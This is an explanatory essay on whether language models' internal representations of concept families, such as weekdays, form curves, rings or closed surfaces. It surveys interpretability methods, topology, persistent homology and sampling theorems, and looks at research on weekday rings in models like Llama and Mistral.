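# Do a neural network's concepts form a manifold or a closed surface? The evidence for low-dimensional concept manifolds

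## What it means for concepts to lie on a manifold

A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, usually curved shape on which a neural network's internal states for a family of related concepts appear to lie. Such families include the days of the week, colours, and the years of the twentieth century. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, report circles for some families and open curves or curved sheets for others. Whether any of these shapes is a closed surface, like a sphere, is a question of topology, the study of features that stretching and bending don't change, such as ends, edges and holes.

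### Activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The list for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, is called an activation. In the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, an activation has 768 numbers. It can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, so many activations together can form a shape. A language model starts with token embeddings, which are fixed vectors for each item in its vocabulary, and its layers then add information from the surrounding text. For example, "bank" has a single token embedding, but its activation after "river" differs from its activation after "savings".

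A point's coordinates mean little on their own. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) imagines two networks trained on the same photographs. One places a Persian cat at some point in 512 dimensions, and the other places it at an unrelated point in 2,048. If the two representations have anything in common, it is how the points in each are arranged relative to one another.

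Activations with 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers usually begin with principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot of the first two or three components gives a simplified picture of the cloud, but it can hide variation in the other directions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted activations for weekdays and months that earlier work had drawn as flat rings, and found that the loops also rise and fall along the third component.

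A linear probe looks for one known quantity in a network's activations. The researcher collects activations for labeled inputs, such as song titles with their release years, and fits the weighted sum of coordinates that best predicts the label. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher can use steering, which means changing an activation in the middle of a computation and observing the output. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual method, which is to average the activations of some true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and add the difference to a new activation.

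A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained without labels to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many vectors. The method aims to break activations down into basic concepts that are either present or absent, a goal Modell and colleagues call radical.

### Concepts as directions

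Behind that goal stands the linear representation hypothesis, on which a concept is a direction in activation space and the strength of the concept is a length along it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims: every concept has a one-dimensional line of its own, and an activation is a sum of a few such concepts. In symbols,

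x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where x is the activation, each v is the fixed direction of one concept, and each a is that concept's strength, zero for most concepts on most inputs. The number of concepts m can exceed the number of dimensions, an arrangement with the name superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, draws the smallest picture of it, five directions in a plane that point to the corners of a pentagon. No two are perpendicular, so reading one concept picks up some interference from the others, and the scheme works because few are active at once.

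A single direction suits concepts that can be more or less present, but not concepts that form a cycle. If a network represented each date by a strength along one direction, and that strength changed smoothly and returned to its starting value at the end of the year, then at least two dates half a year apart would have to share the same strength. This is because the difference between a date's strength and the strength six months later has the opposite sign half a year on, so it must be zero somewhere in between. If the strength instead rose all year, New Year's Eve would be as far as possible from New Year's Day. Placing the dates around a circle in a plane avoids both problems. The linear hypothesis also allows each weekday to have its own direction, at equal angles to the other six, but then Tuesday is no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday.

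A concept that takes more than one number to describe can still fit the hypothesis. Latitude and longitude, for example, are two numbers that two directions can hold. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether a representation is irreducible, meaning that no choice of axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A ring is irreducible because, however the axes are turned, a point's left-right position leaves only two options for its up-down position. Engels and colleagues are also careful about the word "linear", since a ring still sits in a flat plane inside activation space. It contradicts the claim that each concept has one line, but not the claim about sums.

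Curves appear even when a single number could represent the concept. A year fits on a straight line, but the next layer of the network reads activations largely through weighted sums, and a weighted sum of the coordinates of a point on a straight line can only give a multiple of the year plus a constant. Modell and colleagues point out that a curve bending through p + 2 dimensions is enough to let weighted sums produce every polynomial in the year up to degree p. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found something of this kind in Llama 2-7b, an open-weights language model, where weighted sums of the activations for songs, films and books could roughly separate the decades of release.

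The curvature also matters for steering. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls in a valley, and the activations for the car's position formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hill, but moving it in a straight line between the activations for two positions produced garbled frames. Sometimes the car also jumped to a third position, where the line crossed the curve.

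### Manifolds, edges and closed surfaces

A manifold is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension. A circle is a manifold because any short enough piece of it looks like a piece of a line. A figure eight is not, because it looks like an X near the crossing, and an X can't be bent into a line. A piece of string isn't one either, because at each end the line continues on only one side. Mathematicians widen the definition to include shapes with such edges, which they call manifolds with boundary. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. This number doesn't depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. For example, one coordinate is enough to locate any point along a thread, even when the thread is tangled up in a three-dimensional box.

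| Shape | Everyday example | Intrinsic dimension | Boundary | Closed surface? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | a piece of string | 1 | two ends | no |
| Circle | a rubber band | 1 | none | no, it is a curve |
| Disc | a plate | 2 | the rim | no |
| Sphere | the skin of a football | 2 | none | yes |
| Torus | the skin of a ring doughnut | 2 | none | yes |

A closed surface is a two-dimensional manifold of finite extent without a boundary. One example is the torus, which is the natural shape for two cyclic quantities at once, such as the hour of the day and the day of the year, because each point on it is a pair of angles. You can make a torus from a square sheet by joining the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom. This requires stretching the sheet in three dimensions but not in four, as *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) notes,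 and a network has more than four dimensions available. Topologists distinguish such shapes by their Betti numbers, which count pieces, loops and voids.

Papers on concept manifolds often assume that the set is compact, which Modell and colleagues loosely describe as "closed and bounded". Here "closed" means that the set contains its limit points. A segment with its two endpoints and a disc with its rim are both compact, but neither is a closed surface, so assuming compactness does not amount to claiming that concepts form a closed surface.

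### One concept family, its activations, and everything else

"Concepts form a manifold" can refer to the values of a concept in the world, the activations those values produce, or the set of everything the network represents. Readers can easily take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Researchers define a concept's possible values, and the shape those values form, independently of any network. Modell describes time as a line, place as a plane or a sphere, and colour as a cylinder or a cube. These shapes are choices about how to describe the world, and sometimes more than one is reasonable, as the two options for colour show. The months repeat every year, which is a reason to look for a ring in a network but is not evidence that the network contains one.

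Modell and colleagues hypothesize that a concept's values match one to one with the directions that represent them in the activations, and that small changes in value make small changes in direction. They call this the continuous correspondence hypothesis. If this holds and the set of values is compact, a standard theorem makes the two sets homeomorphic, meaning identical up to stretching and bending. An interval of values then gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and m separate values give m separate points.

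The last case is a problem for popular examples such as the days of the week. Under this theorem, the seven days yield seven points, and nothing in the theorem implies that these points are samples from a ring. Drawing a ring through them requires an order for the days and a reason to think the manifold continues between the points. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activation space, illustrates the need for an order. The manifold-fitting methods it evaluates apply only to concepts with ordered values, such as days and years, and it leaves unordered concepts, such as animals, to future work.

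Edges, like order, are not reliable evidence about the shape of a network's representation. Modell's probe fits a smooth map from a set of values that the researcher specifies. For time, that set was the interval from 1950 to 2020, and the resulting curve has two ends because the list of songs, films and books has a first and a last year. For place, the set was a rectangle around the mainland United States, and the result was a sheet with edges, as it would be even if the network represented the whole Earth as a sphere. This kind of work can show that a family's activations vary smoothly with its values, and how they bend. It cannot show whether the full shape has a boundary, because the researcher's choice of values already imposes one.

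Modell treats the set of everything the network represents as a product, in which each input has a value for time, a value for place, and so on through all the concepts, plus a remainder. The dimensions of a product's parts add up. Time has one dimension and place has two, so if the activations keep them apart and let them vary independently, the whole set has at least three dimensions, too many for a surface, closed or not. Even strong evidence that one family of concepts forms a sphere or torus would therefore not show that the whole set does.

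A search of the web and preprints found no author who claims that the whole set of a network's concepts is a closed surface. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) comes closest. It hypothesises that all the activations a language model can produce at a given layer lie in one smooth, compact, connected manifold. A compact manifold can have a boundary, so it need not be closed. The manifold is also not two-dimensional, as a surface would be. Mabrok ran six small models on encyclopedia text, took about 1,800 activations per layer, and estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional cloud, a point's second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than its nearest. The estimates peaked in the middle layers, at 19 to 22 by one method and 23 to 30 by another.

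Those numbers are good evidence that activations occupy far fewer dimensions than the 768 to 2,048 available, but weak evidence that they form a manifold, because this kind of estimator returns a number for any set of points, even one that branches or changes dimension from place to place. The sample of 1,800 points is also very small, given that a box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners.

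Other passages come close only in wording. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) describes the vectors of all meaningful utterances as winding through space "like a complex surface", but this is a simile, and the paper does not call the surface closed. Some networks do put everything on a sphere, regardless of meaning. The OpenAI text-embedding model that Modell and colleagues used, for example, rescales every output to length one, so all its outputs lie on a 3,071-dimensional sphere. Even for a single concept, the closed shape can be an illustrator's choice. In *new video* (2025), a mailing-list thread about a teaching film on how a model represents cats, a viewer asked why the cats were on the surface and not inside it. Touretzky replied that nothing guarantees the surface closes and that the film-makers had chosen to draw it that way.

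### How much the word "manifold" claims

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) claim in a section heading of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that manifolds are ubiquitous in language models. They ran template sentences through Llama 3.1-8B, varying little except one value, such as an age, a temperature or a colour, and found smooth curved arrangements in the principal components of the activations. Steering from the average activation for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, shifted the model's output probabilities smoothly. This is decent evidence that the arrangement matters to the model's behaviour. "Ubiquitous" overstates the result, though, because they chose concepts that already vary continuously.

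In a footnote to the same paper, Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope". Empirically, they mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. They adopt the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption, but say that whether real activations satisfy it is an open problem. A thin, curved cloud of points can be a manifold in the loose sense even if it branches, crosses itself or breaks into clumps, but asking whether a surface is closed makes sense only under the strict definition.

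## What must hold before a closed surface is a justified model

Modeling a concept family's activations as a closed surface assumes several things, any of which can be false while the others are true. The activations must form a shape that needs exactly two coordinates around every point, has no edge, stays within a finite region, and never crosses itself or pinches. The regions between sampled points must also belong to the shape, which the samples alone cannot show.

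### How each condition fails

People usually describe colours by three coordinates (hue, saturation and brightness), but a surface has only two. A surface could still appear if the researcher held one of the three fixed, or if the network ignored it. The number of coordinates needed can also change from place to place, as on a sheet with a thread hanging from it, so tests of local dimension make a separate estimate around each point.

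Edges are common because most quantities have limits. The hour of the day is cyclic but temperature is not, so the natural shape for the two together is a tube, with one rim at the lowest temperature and the other at the highest. A surface closes if both coordinates return to their starting values, as they do for a pair of numbers in clock arithmetic, or if its edges shrink to points. The top and bottom edges of a map of the world or the night sky shrink in this way because each represents a single point, the pole.

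A finite sample can't show whether a surface is compact. A sphere with a single point missing isn't compact, because it lacks a limit point, but a sample of its points could equally have come from a full sphere. Assuming compactness is harmless for most concept families, but it matters more for whole numbers, which have no largest member, because the activations for 1 to 100 don't determine where the curve goes after 100.

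A sheet that passes through itself is not a surface, for the same reason that a figure eight is not a manifold. A torus also stops being a surface if you squeeze its tube to a point, because two cones then meet there tip to tip. In a network, a crossing would mean that two unrelated values share an activation, so later layers couldn't tell them apart. A crossing in a plot is weak evidence of this, because sheets that are separate in activation space can overlap when projected into three dimensions. For example, the Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside, must cross itself in three dimensions but not in four.

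The stretches between the samples also need checking. A researcher studying colours can show a vision network as many intermediate shades as she likes. No input lies halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so with weekdays she can only steer the network's activation to a midpoint and see how the network behaves. Sensible behaviour there is some evidence that the network can use activations between the samples, but ordinary text may never produce them.

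### The possible closed surfaces

If all the conditions hold and the surface is in one piece, the classification theorem implies that it is a sphere, one or more tori joined together, or one or more projective planes joined together. You join two surfaces by cutting a disc out of each and gluing the rims together. You make a projective plane by gluing each point on a disc's rim to the opposite point. Joining two projective planes makes a Klein bottle, which you can also build from a square in the same way as a torus, but with one pair of edges given a twist before gluing.

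The Euler characteristic helps to tell closed surfaces apart. It is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces when the surface is divided into triangles. An octahedron, which is a sphere with flat faces, gives 6 − 12 + 8 = 2, and every other way to divide a sphere also gives 2. For g tori joined together the result is 2 − 2g, and for k projective planes joined together it is 2 − k. The torus and the Klein bottle both have an Euler characteristic of 0, so we also need to know whether a clock face that slides around the surface can come back as its mirror image. This can happen on a Klein bottle or a projective plane, but not on a sphere or a torus. Together, these two properties identify the surface.

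The Euler characteristic alone doesn't show that a surface is closed. A flat ring cut from paper has Euler characteristic 0, the same as a torus, and a disc has 1, the same as a projective plane. Betti numbers carry more information because they count pieces, loops and voids separately, while the Euler characteristic combines those counts into one number: pieces minus loops plus voids.

| Shape | Boundary | Euler characteristic | Betti numbers modulo 2 | Betti numbers modulo 3 |
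|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | one rim | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Sphere | none | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Torus | none | 0 | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Klein bottle | none | 0 | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Projective plane | none | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

The last two columns differ because of the arithmetic a computer uses to count holes. It gives each triangle a direction around its three edges, then adds up the edges of all the triangles. On a torus, you can choose directions so that neighbouring triangles run opposite ways along every shared edge. The edges then cancel, and the computer counts a void. On a Klein bottle, any choice of directions leaves some shared edges running the same way twice, so they add up to 2 instead of cancelling. Modulo 2, where only odd and even matter, 2 equals zero, so the computer still counts a void. Modulo 3, 2 doesn't equal zero, so the computer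 counts no void and one fewer loop. Betti numbers computed only modulo 2 therefore can't distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle, and those computed only modulo 3 can't distinguish a projective plane from a disc.

A compact surface in one piece has a void, modulo 2, exactly when it has no boundary. In the table, for example, the closed surfaces all have one void modulo 2 and the disc has none. So if a researcher already knows that the activations form a compact surface in one piece, finding a void shows that the surface is closed. Without that knowledge, a void does not show that they form a closed surface. A football with a thick leather wall and a sphere with a hair growing out of it both have the Betti numbers (1, 0, 1), but neither is a closed surface.

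### Finding holes in a set of points

Any finite set of activations is, strictly, a set of separate points with no loops or voids. Persistent homology gets around this by joining points at growing distances:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of points.
2. Pick a threshold and join every pair that is no farther apart. Where three points are all within the threshold of one another, fill in the triangle; where four are, fill in the tetrahedron; and so on.
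3. Compute the Betti numbers of the result.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat, recording the distance at which each hole appears and the distance at which it fills in.

The shape built in step 2 is called a Vietoris–Rips complex. The record from step 4 is a barcode, with one bar for each hole. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) gives the usual reading, which treats long bars as structure and short bars as noise.

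Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 are each 0.868 from their neighbours, so below that distance threshold they form seven separate pieces with no loops. At 0.868 the neighbours join into a heptagon, and the Betti numbers become (1, 1, 0). At 1.564 each point also joins the points two steps away, and triangles fill a band around the ring but leave the middle open. At 1.950 every point joins every other and the loop fills in. The loop's bar therefore runs from 0.868 to 1.950, which most people would call long.

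The six corners of an octahedron lie at distance 1 from the centre, in both directions along three perpendicular axes. Opposite corners are 2 apart, and all other pairs are 1.414 apart. At a threshold of 1.414, twelve edges and eight triangles appear at once and form the octahedron's surface. No tetrahedron fills in, because any four corners include an opposite pair. Until the threshold reaches 2, the Betti numbers are (1, 0, 1), the same as those of a sphere.

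Six points like these can easily arise without a closed surface. Suppose a network represents hot and cold, loud and quiet, and rich and poor as three pairs of opposites, each pair along its own direction, with the three directions at right angles and all six concepts equally strong. The six activations are then the corners of an octahedron, and persistent homology finds a sphere. But this network is a standard example of concepts represented as separate directions, and it need not produce any activations on the octahedron's eight faces.

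A loop through seven points is good evidence that their distances follow a cyclic order, though not that anything lies between them. If the points were all equally far from one another, they would fill in at the moment they joined, and no loop would appear at any threshold.

What a loop in a barcode means also depends on the distance scale. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* analyzes the Trott curve, which consists of four separate ovals. In its barcode, four loops last from a distance of 0.01 to 0.12, one for each oval. After they fill in, another loop appears because the ovals are arranged in a ring, but no path around that ring stays on the curve. Separate clumps of activations arranged in a ring would produce a similar bar.

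### How many points are enough

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, worked out when a sample determines the holes of the shape it came from. They place a ball of the same radius around every sample point and prove that the union of the balls has the same holes as the shape, under certain conditions on the spacing of the points, the noise and the shape's reach.

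The reach of a shape is the largest distance within which every position has a single nearest point on the shape. It is small if the shape bends sharply anywhere or if two separate parts almost touch. A circle or sphere has a reach equal to its radius. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* points out that two crossing lines have a reach of zero, because some positions arbitrarily close to the crossing are equally near to both lines. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a shape that crosses itself.

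The gap is the greatest distance from any point of the shape to the nearest sample. *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues, 2022) proved that samples without noise are enough to recover a manifold's homotopy type if the gap is below 0.586 of the reach, up from the earlier limit of 0.387. The limit falls to 0.414 if the shape need not be a manifold and may, for example, have parts of different dimensions. It falls to 0.172 if the noise can be as large as the gap. On a circle, the 0.586 limit requires six evenly spaced points, and the 0.172 limit requires 19.

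The seven points on the unit circle have a gap of 0.445, which is small enough only if we assume in advance that the shape is a manifold. The octahedron's gap, measured on the sphere through its corners, is 0.919. This exceeds all the limits, so there is no guarantee that its Betti numbers, which match a sphere's, are those of the underlying shape.

Even the guarantee for the circle holds only if the points were sampled from a circle. Seven separate points are themselves a compact manifold of dimension zero, with a reach of 0.434 (half the distance between neighbours), and the sample covers that manifold perfectly. The theorem therefore applies to the same data under either assumption. Small balls correctly recover seven points, and larger balls would correctly recover a circle if there were one. Because the theorem starts by assuming a shape, researchers can't use it to determine which shape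 they sampled.

For random samples the theorem also gives a sufficient number of points. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* simplifies the formula to

m > β (log β + d + log(1/δ)), with β = 16ᵈν/τᵈ

where m is the number of points, d the dimension of the shape, ν its length, area or volume, τ its reach, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. For a 90% guarantee, this comes to about 800 points on a unit circle and about 40,000 on a unit sphere. A four-dimensional shape with reach 1 and volume 1,000 would need 1,592,570,365. The formula is generous, and far fewer well-placed points can succeed, but it also assumes that every part of the shape is equally likely to be sampled. Ordinary text doesn't come close to that, since it mentions some years, places and colours far more often than others.

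Noise can do more damage than sparse sampling. Blumberg, Gal and colleagues (2012) warn that a small share of bad samples can change persistent homology arbitrarily. In the two small examples above, one stray point at the centre of the seven-point ring makes the loop fill in at a distance of 1 instead of 1.950, and one at the centre of the octahedron prevents the void from appearing at all. The original theorem excludes such points by assuming that all samples lie in a thin region around the manifold. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) shows that, under several models of noise, a researcher can relax this assumption by cleaning the sample first.

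The usual way to reduce noise in activations is to average them over many sentences that mention the same value. This removes most of the variation caused by context, but it leaves only one point per value, however many sentences are averaged.

Later versions of the theorem change the setting but keep the main assumption. Mirzaie (2025), in *On topology estimation of submanifolds in Riemannian manifolds by random points*, allows the surrounding space to be curved but still assumes a compact manifold of positive reach. *Complex Links and Hilbert-Samuel Multiplicities* (2020) describes a version for manifolds with a boundary, where the boundary must also have sufficient reach. Attali and colleagues drop the boundary requirement by treating such a manifold as a set of positive reach. Their theorem is therefore more useful for recovering holes but less useful as evidence for a surface, because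 it recovers the holes correctly whether or not the shape is a surface.

### A torus or a sphere with two loops

Researchers usually test for a torus by looking for its Betti numbers, (1, 2, 1). A sphere with two loops attached at one point has the same Betti numbers, both modulo 2 and modulo 3. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) introduces a test that distinguishes the two shapes by their cup-length.

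The torus and the sphere with strings differ in whether the cuts that block their loops cross. On a torus, a cut around the tube blocks every loop that runs the long way around, and a cut along the tube's length blocks every loop that runs the short way. These two cuts cross at one point. On the sphere with strings, one cut blocks each loop, and the cuts never meet because they are on different strings. The cup product is the algebraic version of this crossing. The cup-length is the largest number of hole-detecting classes whose product can be nonzero, which is 2 for the torus and 1 for the sphere with strings.

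Ivshina and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points from a torus and 2,000 from a sphere with two circles attached. Both shapes had the same pattern of long bars in their ordinary barcodes, but only the torus had a cup-length of 2. With 2,000 points on a torus whose tube had a radius of 2, the test identified the torus in every run when the added noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.2. At 0.3, the result depended on how many points they kept for the computation, and the test identified the torus in none of five runs with 150 points and four of five with 250.

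They also reanalysed recordings from rats' grid cells, brain cells that fire at places arranged in a hexagonal pattern as the animal moves. Earlier researchers had found the torus's Betti numbers in 24 of 27 sets of recordings, and the cup-length test confirmed 17. In two of the ten that failed, all the expected bars were present, but the void opened only after the longest loop had filled in, so the two never existed in the same shape. The other eight had noisy barcodes, perhaps because of too few cells or the subsampling. The lower count doesn't refute the torus, but it does show how many recordings had passed only the looser Betti-number test.

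The cup-length test does not establish that a surface is closed. The theorem behind it assumes a closed, connected, orientable surface and concludes that the surface contains a torus. When Ivshina and colleagues cut a patch out of a torus, the result still passed the test even though it had an edge. A torus with a circle or a sphere attached at one point also passed, though it isn't a surface. The test also doesn't exclude the Klein bottle, because their program works modulo 2, where the Klein bottle has a cup-length of 2 as well. Excluding it also requires checking that each of the two cohomology classes gives zero when multiplied by itself.

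### When activations inherit the topology of the world

If a network's inputs vary over a closed surface, its activations also form a closed surface, as long as no two inputs produce the same activation. This is because ordinary network layers are continuous, and a continuous one-to-one map from a compact space preserves its topology, as in the continuous correspondence hypothesis.

*Semantic Topological Spaces*, an informal online post, describes two ways a layer can merge distinct points. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can flatten the space, as when a sphere collapses into a disc and its front and back coincide. A layer can also fold the space. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so two inputs become identical if they differ only in a coordinate where both are negative. Neither necessarily merges points within a particular concept family. For example, a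 projection from 768 dimensions to 100 can keep all the points of a thin surface distinct.

A less obvious problem is that the inputs themselves may not form a closed surface. Photographs of a motionless cat, taken from every direction at a fixed distance and turned so that the cat is upright, form a tube, not a sphere as the post claims. The camera positions do form a sphere, but when the camera is directly overhead, no edge of the picture is naturally the top, so the picture's rotation depends on the side from which the camera arrived. Overhead views in every rotation therefore form one rim of the tube, and views from directly below form the other. A network that preserved this topology perfectly would contain a surface with two edges, which is not closed.

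The argument that activations inherit their continuity from the inputs hardly applies to language models, because text is made of separate tokens and no continuous path of inputs leads from one weekday to the next. If the activations for a family of words lie along a continuous shape, that continuity has to come from training.

Networks can also create holes that their inputs don't have. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny example with one input x, four hidden units and two outputs:

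p₁ = max(0, 1 − |x − ½|) and p₂ = max(0, 1 − |x + ½|)

As x increases from −1.5 to 1.5, the output point (p₁, p₂) starts at (0, 0) and reaches (0, 1) at x = −0.5. It then moves in a straight line to (1, 0) at x = 0.5, and finally returns to (0, 0). The network therefore maps an interval onto the outline of a triangle, which is topologically a circle. Two copies of the network, one for each coordinate of a square, map the square onto a torus with eight hidden units and four outputs in total.

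When the network closes the interval into a loop, it loses only the difference between the two ends. For a clock that runs from 0:00 to 24:00, it should lose that difference, because both ends are midnight. A hole the network has made may therefore represent the concept well. Beshkov proves only that suitable weights exist, and notes that training may not find them. Such networks are also continuous, so they can't cut a connected set of inputs into pieces. Destroying a hole is easier than making one. For example, a layer that keeps only the horizontal coordinate of a circle turns it into a segment.

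### Spheres that come from normalisation

OpenAI's text-embedding model places all its outputs on a sphere, and something similar happens inside almost every language model. Most models rescale the activation before each block of computation. In GPT-2, a normalisation layer subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The result always has an average of zero and a length very close to √768, about 27.7, so it lies almost exactly on a 766-dimensional sphere. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and adds another, which shifts its centre. Some newer models skip the subtraction and get a sphere with one more dimension.

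This sphere is a closed manifold but not a surface, and random numbers would land on it as reliably as meaningful text. A concept family occupies only a small part of the sphere, and that part can have any shape that fits, including an open curve or a few separate points. Beshkov mentions a related problem with his own theory, which assumes inputs without holes and so doesn't apply to normalised data.

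Rescaling can also produce a false positive of the right dimension. Dividing each point in a shapeless three-dimensional ball by its distance from the centre puts every point on an ordinary two-dimensional sphere. The ball could be, for example, a set of activations reduced to three principal components. If the points cover all directions densely enough, persistent homology will correctly give Betti numbers of (1, 0, 1), but the rescaling created the void. Rescaling can also create curvature, because giving all the points on a straight line that misses the origin the same length bends the line into an arc. Running random points through the same steps would expose both effects.

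## Days of the week: a ring or seven separate states

The days of the week are the most closely studied concept family in language models. Several groups have found that the activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, but they disagree about how a network uses the circle and whether any activations lie between neighboring days. The family forms a closed curve if activations fill these gaps. Otherwise, it consists of seven separate clumps that researchers have connected with a curve.

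### Finding the ring

Engels and colleagues found the ring with a method that had no instruction to look for weekdays. They were searching for irreducible representations, the kind that no choice of axes can split into simpler parts. Real activations rarely meet the exact definition, so they used two scores for a cloud of points f in a plane:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

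The separability index S is the lowest mutual information between a point's two coordinates, a and b, when the axes are turned to many angles. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one coordinate from the other. S is zero if some pair of axes gives independent coordinates, as latitude and longitude might. The mixture index M is the largest share of the points that a thin strip across the plane can cover, where v sets the strip's angle, c its position and ε its width. M is high if many points have a coordinate of zero on one of the axes, as they would if each breed of dog had its own axis. A ring has a high S and a low M.

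The candidates came from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and on Mistral 7B, an open-weights language model. Two dictionary vectors can reach every point in a plane, but nearly every point then needs both, which the training penalty discourages. An autoencoder therefore tends to learn many vectors spread around a ring, each covering part of it. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting clouds of points.

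The weekday group's scores ranked it ninth among 1,000 groups from GPT-2. The researchers had already picked out the group by eye, so its rank shows only that the scores agree with a human judgment. The autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations formed seven clumps at the corners of a heptagon. The method may have exaggerated the clumping, because an autoencoder that uses few vectors per activation tends to reconstruct similar activations in the same way.

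The calendar order has held up well in later work. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each day in three language models and looked for the shortest round trip through the seven averages. Of the 360 possible round trips, the shortest followed the calendar every time they fitted a ring. This is strong evidence of circular order, but patterns in text can be enough to produce such an order, and persistent homology finds a loop in seven evenly spaced points even if nothing lies between them.

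### Using the ring to answer questions

A network can contain a ring without using it. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting day and every delay from one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered eight correctly, one more than expected from guessing, even though its weekday ring is among the clearest.

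They then tested whether the ring affects the answers Mistral and Llama give. At the token naming the starting day, they found the plane in which the seven days best fit a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that starts from that day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token of the question.

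Moving the activation within the autoencoder's plane also shifted Mistral toward the new answer, which makes it less likely that the result depends on fitting a circle to a few prompts. At layer 8, this left the original answer's score 2.01 points below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 points for the plane fitted to the prompts. When reused at layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane kept its effect (2.32 points), but the fitted plane lost its effect.

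They also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, on a grid of 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles. The predicted day depended mainly on the angle, which supports the view that the angle encodes the day. The experiment can't show whether angles between two days have their own meaning, because the researchers recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position. The grid was therefore bound to divide into regions with one day each.

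Llama 3.1 8B seems to combine the starting day with the delay in the feed-forward block of layer 18, a bank of simple units (neurons) that processes each token separately. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) searched for a few directions in activation space such that copying only those coordinates from one question to another would change the answer in a predictable way. With eight directions at the final token, they could swap the starting day in 98.7% of tests just before the block. Just after it, they could no longer swap the starting day cleanly, but they could swap the answer in 98.3% of tests. They found no weekday ring at the final token there, and one appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, so the network does not seem to get from Monday to Wednesday by turning a ring.

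The network appears to compute an ordinary sum at layer 18. The evidence is clearest for months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant coordinates from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model usually answered 14, because August is the eighth month. It sometimes answered 114. When they copied the coordinates from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February. The activations also kept 3 and 15 apart, even though both stand for March. A network that added by rotating around a ring of twelve months would have lost that difference.

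The network does use rings to add, but their periods don't match the seven-day week. It represents a sum by its positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position, while the position on the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues traced most of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

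The evidence is messier for weekdays than for months. The sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5, and a separate steering experiment worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues could not explain these numberings, but the two may be the same. If Monday is 5, the sums from 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to the following Friday, and on circles of period 2, 5 and 10 they fall at the same points as the numbers 0 to 6. That would explain why both numberings worked, but not why Monday would count as 5.

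They also point to errors. With Monday as 1, Llama 3.1 8B answered 95.2% of weekday questions correctly when the sum stayed within the week and 64.9% when it passed Sunday. On a ring, no day is first, so crossing Sunday shouldn't matter. But for weekdays, this is weak evidence against a ring. The model got 87.8% right when the sum passed Sunday once and 25% when it passed Sunday twice, so most of the drop comes from long delays, which could also be difficult for a network that adds by rotating around a ring.

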